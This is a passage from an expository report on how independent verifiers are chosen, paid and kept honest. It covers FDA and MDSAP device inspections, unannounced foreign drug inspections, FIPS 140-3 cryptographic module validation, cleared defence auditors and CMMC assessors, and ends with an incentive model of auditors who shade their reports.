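In 2002 Congress told the FDA to accredit private organisations to inspect plants that make medium- and high-risk medical devices. The U.S. Code requires these inspectors to be independent of all manufacturers and to take no part in designing or selling regulated products. They must keep what they learn confidential from everyone except the FDA, and report publicly each year on how well they have followed the conflict-of-interest rules.

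The plant chooses an inspector from the FDA's list and pays whatever fee the two agree on, as in the carbon market. Several rules limit the resulting pressure:

- The plant qualifies only if its last FDA inspection did not call for official action.
- The FDA can reject the plant's choice if the relationship between the two companies worries it.
- The inspector must send the report to the FDA and the plant at the same time, within three weeks, so the plant gets no private preview of the final text.
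- The FDA, not the inspector, decides the official classification, and it can still inspect the plant itself.

Congress also worried that the FDA would use private inspectors to save money. The law suspends the scheme for a year if the agency's spending on its own device inspections fell short of a target in each of the previous two years. The target starts from the 2002 budget and rises by 5% a year, so by 2022 it was about 2.65 times the original amount.

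Few companies used the scheme at first. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that private organisations had carried out only two independent inspections by October 2006, more than two years after the FDA cleared the first organisation to inspect alone. A company could combine inspections for several countries and choose a convenient date, but it had to pay for a visit that the FDA would have made free, perhaps years later. To qualify, it also had to sell, or plan to sell, a device in another country that recognised the same inspector. The authority for the scheme ends on 1 October 2027 unless Congress renews it.

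The Medical Device Single Audit Program, or MDSAP, has attracted far more companies. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly recognise private auditing organisations, and regulators check these organisations' work by visiting their offices and watching audits. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the auditor. One audit covers the requirements of all five countries, and the FDA can accept it in place of a routine inspection. Thousands of sites take part, partly for convenience and partly because Canada has required MDSAP certificates since 2019 from makers of all but the lowest-risk devices. Private checks of devices have failed before, including in the French breast implant case.

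### Warning the plant in advance

An investigator with full access may still not see how a plant normally operates. The FDA has almost always inspected American drug plants without warning, but it used to announce most foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022). The report warns that plants may have used the time to fix problems before investigators arrived. It adds that investigators often relied on the plant for translation, and it questions whether foreign inspections were equivalent to domestic ones.

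The FDA gave notice partly to arrange visas, travel and site access, and to make sure the right records and staff would be available (Sweeney 2025, *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*). No law requires notice for drug plants, though section 704 requires it for device plants unless the FDA is investigating a specific problem.

In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot in India, later extended to China, to compare announced and unannounced inspections. Plants get at least eight weeks' notice of an announced inspection and 72 hours or less, sometimes under an hour, of an unannounced one. The FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind. By May 2024 it had started 110 unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones, and officials told GAO that the final evaluation was several years away. Unannounced inspections cost more because the FDA sends two investigators for safety instead of the usual one.

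In May 2025, without waiting for the results, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign plants and clarify its policy on investigators refusing hotels and transport offered by the companies they inspect. It argued that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance warning. That is a good reason to inspect foreign plants closely, but it does not show how much more unannounced inspections find, because the foreign plants may have been worse or the FDA may have picked riskier ones.

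Miller and Zeta's *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* reports that the unannounced share of inspections by the FDA's India office rose from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal year 2026, while the China office's share rose from 19% to 61%. Their totals imply that the India office made about 66 unannounced visits in that part of fiscal 2026, compared with 65 in all of fiscal 2025, and that the China office went from about 36 to 70. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* confirms that the number of unannounced drug inspections in the two countries rose over the year.

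Staffing may limit how far this can go. In June 2024, four of the seven drug investigator posts in the India office and seven of the nine in the China office were vacant. The FDA also planned a second pilot in China, with interpreters it would hire itself, but told GAO in July 2025 that it could not start the pilot without more resources. An investigator who arrives unannounced at a Chinese plant may still have to question staff through the plant's own interpreter.

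## Written rules: laboratories that test cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, checks digital signatures or stores secret keys. It can be software inside a phone's operating system, a chip in a self-encrypting disk or a complete device. Its source code is often a trade secret, although some widely used modules are open source. A customer can't judge a module by using it, because a badly encrypted message looks as scrambled as a well encrypted one.

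The United States and Canada have cryptographic modules checked in two stages. First, a private laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, examines the module and its source code. Government reviewers then question the laboratory about its report and decide whether to issue a certificate. In carbon verification, not every report goes through an equivalent second stage, and drug inspection has no private first stage.

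The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have run this programme since 1995. Before then, each government office had to assess encryption products itself and vendors had to support every assessment, according to their *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). American federal agencies must now use validated modules to encrypt sensitive unclassified information, and Canada recommends that its departments do the same. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, according to its programme overview, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules, and over 1,000 of those validations are active.

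The current standard, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels and covers 11 areas, including physical security and the handling of keys. It divides each area into statements that must be true of the module. For each statement, it specifies the evidence the vendor must supply and the tests the laboratory must carry out. For example, if the module must erase its keys on command, the vendor would explain how the erasure works, and the laboratory would give the command and check that the keys were gone.

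### One validation, step by step

The vendor hires a laboratory accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is part of NIST. Lawlor (2025) counted 23 laboratories worldwide in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the testing laboratory Lightship Security. The vendor hands over its documents and either sends the module to the laboratory or prepares it for testing on the vendor's premises. If the module contains another company's technology, the vendor may also need a non-disclosure agreement with that company.

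The laboratory first checks the module's encryption algorithms by running them on set inputs and comparing the results with known answers. It also tests the module's source of randomness, or entropy. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but if the random number generator can start in only a million states, an attacker who knows how it works needs at most a million guesses.

Testers then read the source code and design documents and test the module's functions. Hardware at levels 2 to 4 also needs physical tests, in which testers may try to open the casing without leaving a trace. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggest tools such as utility knives, dentists' picks, a rotary drill, a heat gun and spray coolant. Testers may not use their own equipment, including personal phones as cameras.

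If a module fails a test, the laboratory tells the vendor, which must correct the fault and resubmit the module. The laboratory may send its report to the government only after concluding that the module meets every requirement. The public record therefore does not show how many faults laboratories found and vendors fixed beforehand.

NIST charges the laboratory a fee for the government review, while Canada charges nothing. Reviewers may first check quickly for common problems, which NIST's *Modules In Process*, a guide to the stages, calls a triage review. The full review follows when staff are available. The reviewers read the laboratory's report and supporting documents, then send the laboratory written questions. The laboratory consults the vendor if necessary and returns a corrected package, and the exchange continues until the reviewers have no more comments. If the laboratory does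 not respond for 180 days, the programme normally drops the module. It can also drop a module that has spent two years in review.

A full certificate normally lasts five years and applies only to the versions it names, so fixing a security flaw in the module can invalidate the certificate. NCCoE's *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, describes the resulting dilemma for agencies, which need both the latest patches and a validated module. The programme has a shorter procedure for modules whose vendors have fixed publicly known vulnerabilities, but the laboratory still has to make a submission.

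### What the public can see

Anyone can look up a certificate online. It usually names the vendor, the module, the tested versions, the security level and the laboratory. It also links to the security policy, which summarises what the module does and how it protects information. The vendor's source code and design documents and the laboratory's test report stay confidential. A buyer can therefore learn which algorithms a module uses and how to run it in its approved mode, but cannot check the laboratory's reasoning.

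Vendors can even hide that they have applied. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included 181 modules under government review, nine of them unnamed. When American arms export rules cover a module, NIST reviews it alone and does not share the report with Canada. The public entry then gives the laboratory, the security level and a few other facts, but does not name the vendor or the module.

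A vendor can also let another company build on its validated entropy source without revealing how the source works, much as a supplier does with a drug master file. The vendor gives the reviewers a full assessment and writes a shorter public document for companies that want to use the source. If the vendor has restricted reuse, those companies need its signed permission.

Some certified products have later turned out to be flawed. An outsider who believes that a certified module breaks the standard can file a signed complaint. The complaint must identify the requirement and give technical details, which is difficult without the source code. The programme first asks the laboratory that tested the module whether the complaint has merit. Government reviewers make the final decision, but they start from the opinion of a firm that would have to admit its own mistake to support the complaint. If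 the reviewers confirm a serious flaw, they can add a warning to the certificate or revoke it. Agencies must stop using a module if its certificate is revoked.

### How a laboratory earns and keeps accreditation

*NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) sets out the special requirements for these laboratories, which apply on top of ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. The handbook's four named contributors come from NVLAP, another part of NIST and the Canadian side of the validation programme. The validators also write the examination for laboratories seeking accreditation, send technical assessors and recommend a decision, but NVLAP makes the final decision. The separation between accreditation body and regulator is weaker than in the EU's carbon market but stronger than in California's, where one agency does both jobs.

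An applicant has a year to complete the process. Independent testers, technical reviewers and people who sign submissions must each pass an examination of about 100 questions, and testers must normally retake it every four years. At least two testers must pass before assessors visit the laboratory, usually for two or three days. The assessors may also give the laboratory a sample module to test.

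NVLAP accredits a laboratory for one year at a time. It visits again after the first year and every two years after that, and it can also visit at any other time, with or without warning. From the second year, the laboratory must submit at least two test reports annually so that the validators have recent work to judge. The laboratory must also keep at least two certified testers.

Changes at the laboratory matter because it holds its clients' secrets. It must announce a move at least a month ahead and explain how it will transport sensitive information. It has 30 working days to report changes among its managers, testers and other key staff. If somebody buys the laboratory, NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security require notice within ten working days of the change taking effect. A competitor could therefore own a laboratory holding a vendor's source code before the accreditation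 body hears of the sale, unless the vendor's contract requires earlier notice.

### Independence from the vendor

A laboratory may not test a module if the laboratory designed, built or coded any part of it, wrote any of its original design documents or has a financial interest in it. The laboratory may test other modules from a company if it owns no part of the company, has completely separate management and deals with the company under contract, as with any other client.

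Consulting is harder to separate from testing. A laboratory may explain the standard to a vendor at any stage, and Lawlor encourages vendors to bring one in early in product development. Once the vendor has designed and developed the module, the laboratory may also write some of the documents the vendor must supply, including the security policy and the entropy assessment, but only by reorganising information the vendor already has. The laboratory must tell the government which documents it wrote and keep a record that traces their content to the vendor's originals. These rules stop a laboratory from approving its own design, but it can still be paid to prepare documents that it will later check.

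The management manual does not require vendors to change laboratories, so a vendor can stay with the same one indefinitely. The government review is the main safeguard against a laboratory that has become too lenient.

### Confidentiality and penalties

Laboratories must have non-disclosure agreements with the staff who test modules and remind staff of their duties when they join and leave. Secret material must carry the label "PROPRIETARY", and testers must encrypt sensitive emails to the reviewers. Each laboratory also signs an agreement with NIST that covers the protection of information.

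Laboratory staff and NIST's reviewers face different penalties for a leak. The reviewers are federal employees, so an unauthorised disclosure is a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, which also covers drug inspectors. The programme's own rules for laboratories rely on contracts and the threat of suspension. The code of ethics adds little beyond a duty to keep their accreditation, describe its scope truthfully and act legally, honestly and ethically.

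The programme also gives laboratories penalty points, mostly for faults in their submissions:

| Points | Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic process error | Leaving out a required document |
| 2–3 | Significant quality error | Ignoring official guidance |
| 4 | Severe process error or misuse | Mishandling sensitive information |
| 5 | Security fault or misrepresentation | Submitting a module with a security flaw |

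If a laboratory collects 12 points within two years, the validators recommend that NVLAP suspend its accreditation for module testing. A laboratory that missed two security flaws would collect only ten points for them, which is below the threshold. NVLAP can also suspend a laboratory that loses key technical staff, submits too few reports or fails to correct problems found during a visit. A suspended laboratory cannot submit new work, and the programme may put its existing submissions on hold. Vendors therefore have a reason to avoid careless laboratories, but little official information to identify them. The programme treats each laboratory's performance data as proprietary and, as of the 2025 manual, was still working out how to collect statistics under FIPS 140-3.

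### The price of a second review

The government review became a serious bottleneck after the move to FIPS 140-3. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, a 2024 account by the consultancy Corsec, used figures from a monitoring project to put the government wait at 647 days in October and 728 the following May. The wait under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, was 393 days that May. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide, attributes delays of up to two years to a shortage of staff and to incomplete or ambiguous submissions. Lawlor estimated that only about 15 people worked on the programme. He also estimated that testing took two to four months for a typical module at level 1, the lowest level, and that the whole validation took about a year.

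In 2024 the programme let vendors request an interim certificate for modules submitted before that January. These certificates required a lighter review and were valid for two years instead of five. atsec's *final call to submit for interim validation*, a notice from a testing laboratory, warned that the lighter review meant the certificates carried less assurance. NIST says the scheme greatly increased the number of submissions it processed, but Lawlor says the scheme did not shorten waits significantly.

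Records of individual modules suggest that any relief was limited. An Amazon module that joined the queue in February 2024 waited 384 days for its review to begin and was still on the list after 826 days, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page on sec-certs, a site that tracks security certificates. Sec-certs also shows that another Amazon module, submitted in May 2025, reached the final stage after 377 days, including 329 spent waiting for a reviewer to start, and that an Intel module submitted that June took 341 days, including a wait of 250. Three modules are too few to establish an average, but in the two later cases most of the delay came before the full review began.

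By October 2025 the programme was planning narrower reviews for some simple modules, and hoped to have no queue by mid-2026. By 30 November 2026, the number of modules in process had fallen to 181, from 236 in September 2025, and NIST listed only 13 as waiting for a review to start. Nine of these had entered that stage since 28 October, and the other four had dates from 2025. Laboratories accounted for much of the remaining delay. Of the 172 modules whose status was public, 65 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments or resubmit its report, and 88 were with government reviewers.

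A review still takes months. Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026) announced that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and expected validation before the end of the year. On 30 November the reviewers were still dealing with the laboratory's replies to their comments. More modules will need review, since sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) listed 231 under test at laboratories on 1 May.

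NIST has been automating the paperwork to speed up the process. The program for testing algorithms already runs automatically, and Celi and colleagues describe a server that extends this automation to whole modules. The laboratory enters the module's type and features, and the server returns a list of applicable tests. The laboratory then submits its evidence in a standard format, and the server flags gaps before a human reviewer sees the report. The server also assembles the security policy from a template. NIST began integrating these tools into the program in 2026.

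Celi and colleagues do not expect to eliminate human review. They give the example of a vendor submitting a network switch as a software module, a mistake that a person would notice even if every field in the form were complete. NIST developed the system with help from the firms under scrutiny, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and several testing laboratories. These firms know where the old process wasted time, but they also benefit if they have to answer fewer questions under the new one.

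The backlog mattered more as the cutoff for older certificates approached. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems but may not choose them for new ones. A vendor still waiting for its FIPS 140-3 certificate could therefore lose new government sales because of a delay it did not cause.

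### Common Criteria and the European scheme

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. It also separates testing from certification: a laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate. The EU's version, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and has two assurance levels. At the "substantial" level, an accredited private body can issue the certificate, so a product may be evaluated and certified without government review. At the "high" level, which involves tougher attacks on the product, the laboratory needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority as well as accreditation. That authority must also issue the certificate itself, approve it or delegate the task to a certification body. The EU thus reserves direct government involvement for the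 products that need the most protection, while in the North American programme government staff review even the simplest module. As in that programme, the public sees a certificate and a description of the product's security features, and the vendor can remove its secrets from the description.

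## Written rules: auditors of classified defence work

The government decides who may see a classified missile design, even one that a defence contractor's own engineers drew. Before the contractor can show the design to an auditor, the government has to approve the auditor and, if the auditor works for a private firm, the firm as well. A confidentiality agreement between the contractor and the auditor is not enough, whereas a software vendor can show its source code to any laboratory it trusts.

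### Clearance and need to know

To see classified information in the United States, a person must be eligible, have a need to know, and sign a non-disclosure agreement with the government. The government grants eligibility, usually called a security clearance, if it concludes after a background investigation that it can trust the person with secrets up to a certain level. The levels are confidential, secret and top secret, depending on how much a leak could damage national security. Need to know is a decision by someone who already holds the information that the person requires it for a particular task. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal industrial security rule at 32 CFR part 117, applies the eligibility and need-to-know requirements to private companies.

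Suppose an auditor with a top secret clearance is checking whether a contractor charged the right number of engineering hours to a missile programme. She needs the timesheets and perhaps enough of the work plan to judge whether the hours are plausible. Her clearance does not entitle her to see the guidance software, which she does not need for the audit.

The auditor's clearance is also not evidence that she can audit, which is what accreditation assesses. A regime that wants auditors who are both skilled and discreet has to check for each separately.

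The government keeps monitoring people after it clears them, partly through automated checks of official records. Employers must report damaging information about their cleared staff, though not rumours, and courts have protected employers from defamation suits over these required reports. Only American citizens can normally get a clearance. The government can give a foreigner limited access, though never to top secret information, if she has rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is available.

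### Clearing the firm

A company needs a facility clearance before any of its employees can see classified information. Despite the name, the clearance is a judgement about the company, not its building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes that judgement for the Pentagon's contractors.

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that it needs access for real work. The company must be organised under American law, be located in the United States or its territories and have a record of honest dealing. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances. The government can also require clearances for other managers and owners with influence over the company, or the company can formally exclude them from classified information.

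DCSA reviews each company's security from time to time, usually with notice but sometimes without. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so. If DCSA invalidates the clearance, the company cannot win new classified contracts. If DCSA revokes it, the company must give up or dispose of the classified material it holds. Accreditation bodies monitor and sanction carbon verifiers in a similar way, except that DCSA checks how well the company guards information, not how well it does its work.

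### Foreign owners

The government treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest could direct its management in a way that might expose classified information or harm classified work. The rule sets no threshold for share ownership. A large foreign loan or heavy dependence on foreign customers can also count. Officials consider the owner's position along with other facts, such as whether the owner's country has a record of spying on the United States.

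The company can often keep its clearance by limiting what the owner can do. The usual remedies depend on how much power the owner has:

| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes for a seat on the board | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information |
| A seat on the board, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins as an outside director |
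| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to the most sensitive information may need a further government finding |
| Control of the company | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared Americans cast the owner's votes, and the company faces no extra limits on access |

The outside directors, trustees and proxy holders must have had no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner. The company must tell the government when it begins negotiating a takeover by a foreign buyer, whereas a cryptographic laboratory may report a sale afterwards.

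### Storage, networks and lost secrets

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises, and must store it in government-approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms. It may process the material only on computer systems that the government has authorised. Top secret documents carry individual numbers, the company counts them every year, and two authorised people must take part in destroying one.

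These rules also apply to the notes of an accountant who works for a cleared firm. She must date her working papers, mark every page with its classification and destroy them when she no longer needs them. If she keeps them for more than 180 days, she must mark them like finished documents.

A company that may have lost classified information must begin an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms the loss or a suspected leak, the company must promptly report it to the government. Its final report must name the people mainly responsible and describe any discipline. The company must also report possible espionage to the FBI. A government agency can therefore spot someone who repeatedly mishandles secrets, if companies are willing to report incidents that embarrass them.

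### An audit inside the system

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), whose auditors are civil servants, does most audits of what contractors charge the Pentagon. The standard audit clause in many negotiated contracts gives the government access to the records behind a contractor's costs, generally until three years after the final payment. A separate DCAA unit, the Field Detachment, handles classified programmes. As in drug inspection, the contractor neither chooses nor pays the auditor, but here the auditor works for the customer, which has an interest in a lower bill.

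Government auditors can enter a contractor's premises by showing their official credentials. If they need classified information, the contractor first confirms their clearances through a government database or a letter from their employer. The person who will disclose the information then decides whether the auditors need to know it. The contractor may show them only what the purpose of the visit requires.

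The industrial security rule protects auditors' independence by letting government staff who oversee a defence purchase keep control of their own work. The contractor's security procedures may not force them to hand that work over. Otherwise, a contractor could use its duty to guard secrets as a reason to read an auditor's draft findings.

The need-to-know rule is a weaker point because, during a visit, an employee of the audited company decides whether the auditors need to see a file, and could use that power to withhold an awkward one. A company that did this openly would be defying its customer, so the greater obstacle may lie within the government. Under the eCFR text, a contractor may not show one agency's classified information to another agency without permission from the agency that controls its classification. Special access programmes have tighter limits than ordinary top secret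 work, and the authority in charge of access decides whom to admit. An office could therefore delay an audit of its own programme by processing the auditors' paperwork slowly.

The Pentagon also has to audit its own accounts. Its Inspector General hires private accounting firms for much of this work and supervises them, so the offices under audit don't choose their auditors. Accountants who examine classified programmes need security clearances, and their firms need facility clearances because they are government contractors too. In every annual audit of the Pentagon as a whole from 2018 to 2024, the auditors were unable to give an opinion, mainly because of poor records and systems.

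### Public accounts that may be wrong on purpose

Federal agencies publish their financial statements, and those statements can give secrets away. A sudden rise in spending on satellites, for example, might reveal a new programme. The Pentagon and others feared that a rigorous audit would force such disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be "Modified" to Shield Classified Programs*. In October 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes the accounting rules for federal agencies, issued a standard to prevent them. FASAB's *SFFAS 56* (2020) allows agencies to depart from the normal rules in these ways:

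1. An agency may change figures and notes if its net results and net position stay the same.
2. It may leave one of its components out of its accounts and move it into another agency's, even if this changes the net results.
3. It may make further changes that FASAB permits in separate interpretations, which may also alter the net results.

An agency might spend $3 billion on a secret satellite and $5 billion on maintenance. Under the first provision, it could report $8 billion for maintenance, making the breakdown wrong but keeping the total right. Under the second, it could move the satellite office into another agency's accounts, which would understate its own spending by $3 billion and overstate the other agency's by the same amount.

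The public cannot work through an example for the third provision because the contents of FASAB's *Interpretation of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 8* are classified. The interpretation has a public summary, but FASAB's *Classified Activities* explains that only people with the right clearance and a need to know can read the full text. Even while the board was preparing the standard, it held two closed reading sessions for agency staff with clearances, according to Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018).

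In the published statements, the total for the whole government is still safer to use than any single agency's, because moving an office from one agency to another should not change it. The auditors' opinion shows whether they found the statements consistent with the accounting rules. Those rules now include SFFAS 56, so a clean opinion does not mean that each line is accurate. Even the statements of an agency with no secrets of its own may include another agency's spending. Agencies commonly print a notice that the rules allow changes to protect classified information, whether or not they have made any.

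The Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) objects that agencies can now misstate what they spent on particular items, though it notes that they must keep separate, accurate accounts for cleared auditors to examine. A published figure can be false and still comply with SFFAS 56, whereas a redacted drug inspection report only leaves information out.

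### Private assessors for unclassified information

Defence contractors also hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of ordinary military parts. The government calls it controlled unclassified information. The industrial security rule does not govern how contractors protect it, and nobody needs a clearance to see it. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under 32 CFR part 170, is a scheme for checking the computer systems that hold it. CMMC does not cover classified information, but it is the part of the defence system that most resembles ordinary accreditation.

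The Pentagon already required contractors to meet 110 security requirements for this information, but largely left them to check themselves. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's Inspector General found in 2019 that contractors did not apply the requirements consistently. The Pentagon created CMMC in 2020 and simplified it in 2024. At level 1, contractors assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. At level 2, either the contractor or a private assessment firm checks the 110 requirements, depending on the contract. At level 3, which adds 24 tougher requirements, government assessors do the assessment.

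The Cyber AB, a non-profit organisation, is the scheme's only accreditation body, under a contract with the Pentagon. eCFR's *Accreditation Body* makes it responsible for authorising assessment firms and ensuring their accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. A firm can start work once authorised and then has 27 months to comply with the standard, according to eCFR. This opened the market sooner, but it lets firms issue certificates before anyone has confirmed that they meet the full standard. The Pentagon's Inspector General has also criticised how the first firms were authorised. The rule still refers to the standard's 2012 edition, not the current one.

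Assessment firms must pass the level 2 security assessment themselves, because they learn their clients' weaknesses. Government assessors carry it out, so firms cannot approve one another. The accreditation body must also pass. In a letter to the Pentagon, The Cyber AB (2026) admitted that its self-assessments had lacked rigour, and that a practice assessment and the official one were more thorough. It also reported that some firms hoping to become assessors had failed. Carbon verifiers face no equivalent requirement to prove that they could produce an accurate emissions report.

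The government also checks whether foreigners own or influence the assessment firms. Staff who take part in assessments must pass a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind used for a secret clearance, though passing it here does not give them one. Under eCFR's *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)*, each assessor also needs a personal certificate, which lasts three years. A contractor can therefore check the qualifications of both the firm and the people it sends.

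Contractors choose and pay their assessment firms. The scheme's conflict-of-interest rules bar people from assessing a company they recently helped prepare, but don't stop them from working as both consultants and assessors. The rules in the eCFR let a junior professional advise some clients and join assessments of others, as long as a certified assessor makes the final decisions. An assessor may assess a rival consultant's client and look for consulting work a month later.

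A contractor that disputes a result can appeal to the assessment firm and then to The Cyber AB, which makes the final decision on the appeal. The Pentagon can still review The Cyber AB's decisions and investigate alleged conflicts of interest there, according to the eCFR. The Pentagon can also reopen the case of a contractor whose certificate has come into doubt.

### A deadline on hold

The Pentagon planned to phase in the scheme over three years. It could require self-assessments in contracts from 10 November 2025 and was to require private assessments from 10 November 2026. Government assessments would follow a year later, and the scheme would apply in full from November 2028. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, suspended the second phase. The department announced the suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), arguing that the cost of compliance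 was driving innovative companies out of defence work.

Officials were to remove the requirement for outside assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Contractors must still meet the security requirements, but for now the Pentagon relies on their self-assessments and a few government checks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) notes that the other deadlines are on hold "until further notice". A task force had 60 days to review the scheme. By late October it had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

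A shortage of assessors was another reason for the suspension, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August The Cyber AB counted just over 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors. They had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025, or roughly 100 a month. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) cites an estimate that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment, not counting small ones. At 100 a month, assessing them would take about seven years.

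This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because many contractors had no reason to hurry before the deadline and the number of assessors was growing. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028. But experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the scheme needed thousands of assessors and had only around 100. The figure of 100 is closer to the number of firms than to the number of individual assessors. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials could waive the requirement, but frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of outside checks.

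The Cyber AB argues that private assessors are needed because self-assessment has failed and the government could not build a large enough inspectorate. It has an interest in that conclusion, though the Inspector General's 2019 findings support its claim about self-assessment. About four-fifths of the assessment firms are small businesses, which The Cyber AB takes as evidence that small companies can afford to comply. But these firms are not typical, because they specialise in security and expect to earn money from passing. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents either had a level 2 certificate or were still working towards one. The survey came from Redspin, which sells certification services.

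### Whether clearances leave too few verifiers

Critics object that clearances shrink the pool of verifiers and slow its growth. According to DCSA figures for late 2024, a new top secret clearance took roughly eight months and a secret one between four and five. Audit firms cannot clear extra staff in advance, because the industrial security rule forbids companies to build up a reserve of cleared employees. A specialist firm without a classified contract cannot apply for clearance, and most foreign experts are ineligible.

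A small pool of qualified auditors can also weaken independence. If only a few firms have both the skill and the clearances, an agency may have to keep the same auditor for years or accept one with ties to the audited companies.

Several measures can reduce the delay in clearing auditors. The government can grant temporary access while an investigation continues, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing damaging. Agencies must generally accept one another's clearances, so an auditor who is already cleared does not usually start again with each new client. A permanent body such as DCAA can keep a cleared staff, so the wait matters mainly when it recruits. These measures don't help much when the government suddenly needs someone with an unusual skill who has never worked on defence.

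CMMC has too few assessors even though they do not need clearances, which suggests that clearances explain only part of the shortage. Assessors do need a similar background investigation, but they also have to train, pass examinations and work for a firm that has secured its own systems. Firms had to make these investments during a three-year pause for rulemaking, without knowing when contractors would have to hire them. Dropping clearances would therefore speed up access to classified work but might not produce enough people who can check it. Arms-control researchers have instead tried to reduce the need for trust, with machines that measure a warhead and show the inspector only whether it passes.

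## Theory and experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

Carbon verifiers, cryptographic laboratories and the firms that assess defence contractors' computer systems are all paid by the companies they check, and those companies can usually hire someone else next time. Economists have modelled how this affects what verifiers report. In India, researchers tested what happens when the audited party neither chooses nor pays its auditor.

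### The basic model

A verifier that finds a fault can report it or shade its report, meaning that it leaves the fault out or plays it down. In the simplest model the verifier cares only about money, and it shades its report if

value of keeping the client > chance of detection × penalty.

In an invented example, a client pays a verifier 100,000 a year. An honest report would lower the verifier's chance of keeping this work by 50 percentage points in each of the next five years, costing it 0.5 × 5 × 100,000 = 250,000 on average. If the verifier shades its report and is caught, it loses 1,000,000 in fines and other business.

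| Who picks the verifier | Chance of detection | Gain from shading | Expected penalty | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 2% | 250,000 | 20,000 | Shades |
| Client | 20% | 250,000 | 200,000 | Shades |
| Random draw, fixed fee | 2% | 0 | 20,000 | Reports honestly |
| Random draw, fixed fee | 20% | 0 | 200,000 | Reports honestly |

When the client hires the verifier, even a tenfold rise in the chance of detection is not enough to deter shading, because that chance would have to exceed 25%. Random assignment removes the gain from shading, since the client's opinion no longer affects the verifier's future work. The result depends partly on treating detection as a single risk over the five years. If the verifier faced a 20% risk every year, its chance of getting caught at least once would be 67%, and honesty would be more profitable. At 2% a year, the chance would be less than 10%,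 and the verifier would still shade its findings.

Random assignment does not stop bribery. In the example, any bribe over 20,000 could tempt a randomly assigned verifier if the chance of detection were 2%, but the bribe would have to exceed 200,000 if the chance were 20%. A fixed fee also gives the verifier no reason to do the work carefully, or at all, unless someone might check it.

Secrecy lowers the chance of detection. If a laboratory passes a dangerous toy, a rival or a consumer group can buy one and test it, but hardly anyone except the vendor and the government's reviewers can notice a flaw that a laboratory overlooks in secret source code. The fall from 20% to 2% in the example represents this loss of outside scrutiny. The real size of the loss is hard to measure because undetected shading leaves no record.

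But secrecy may also weaken the client's threat to leave. A company that changes verifiers has to show its secret to new people, so it may accept an unwelcome report instead. If honesty lowered the chance of renewal by only 10 percentage points, the verifier would have 50,000 at stake, and a 20% chance of detection would be enough to keep it honest, though a 2% chance still would not.

### Reputation and shopping for leniency

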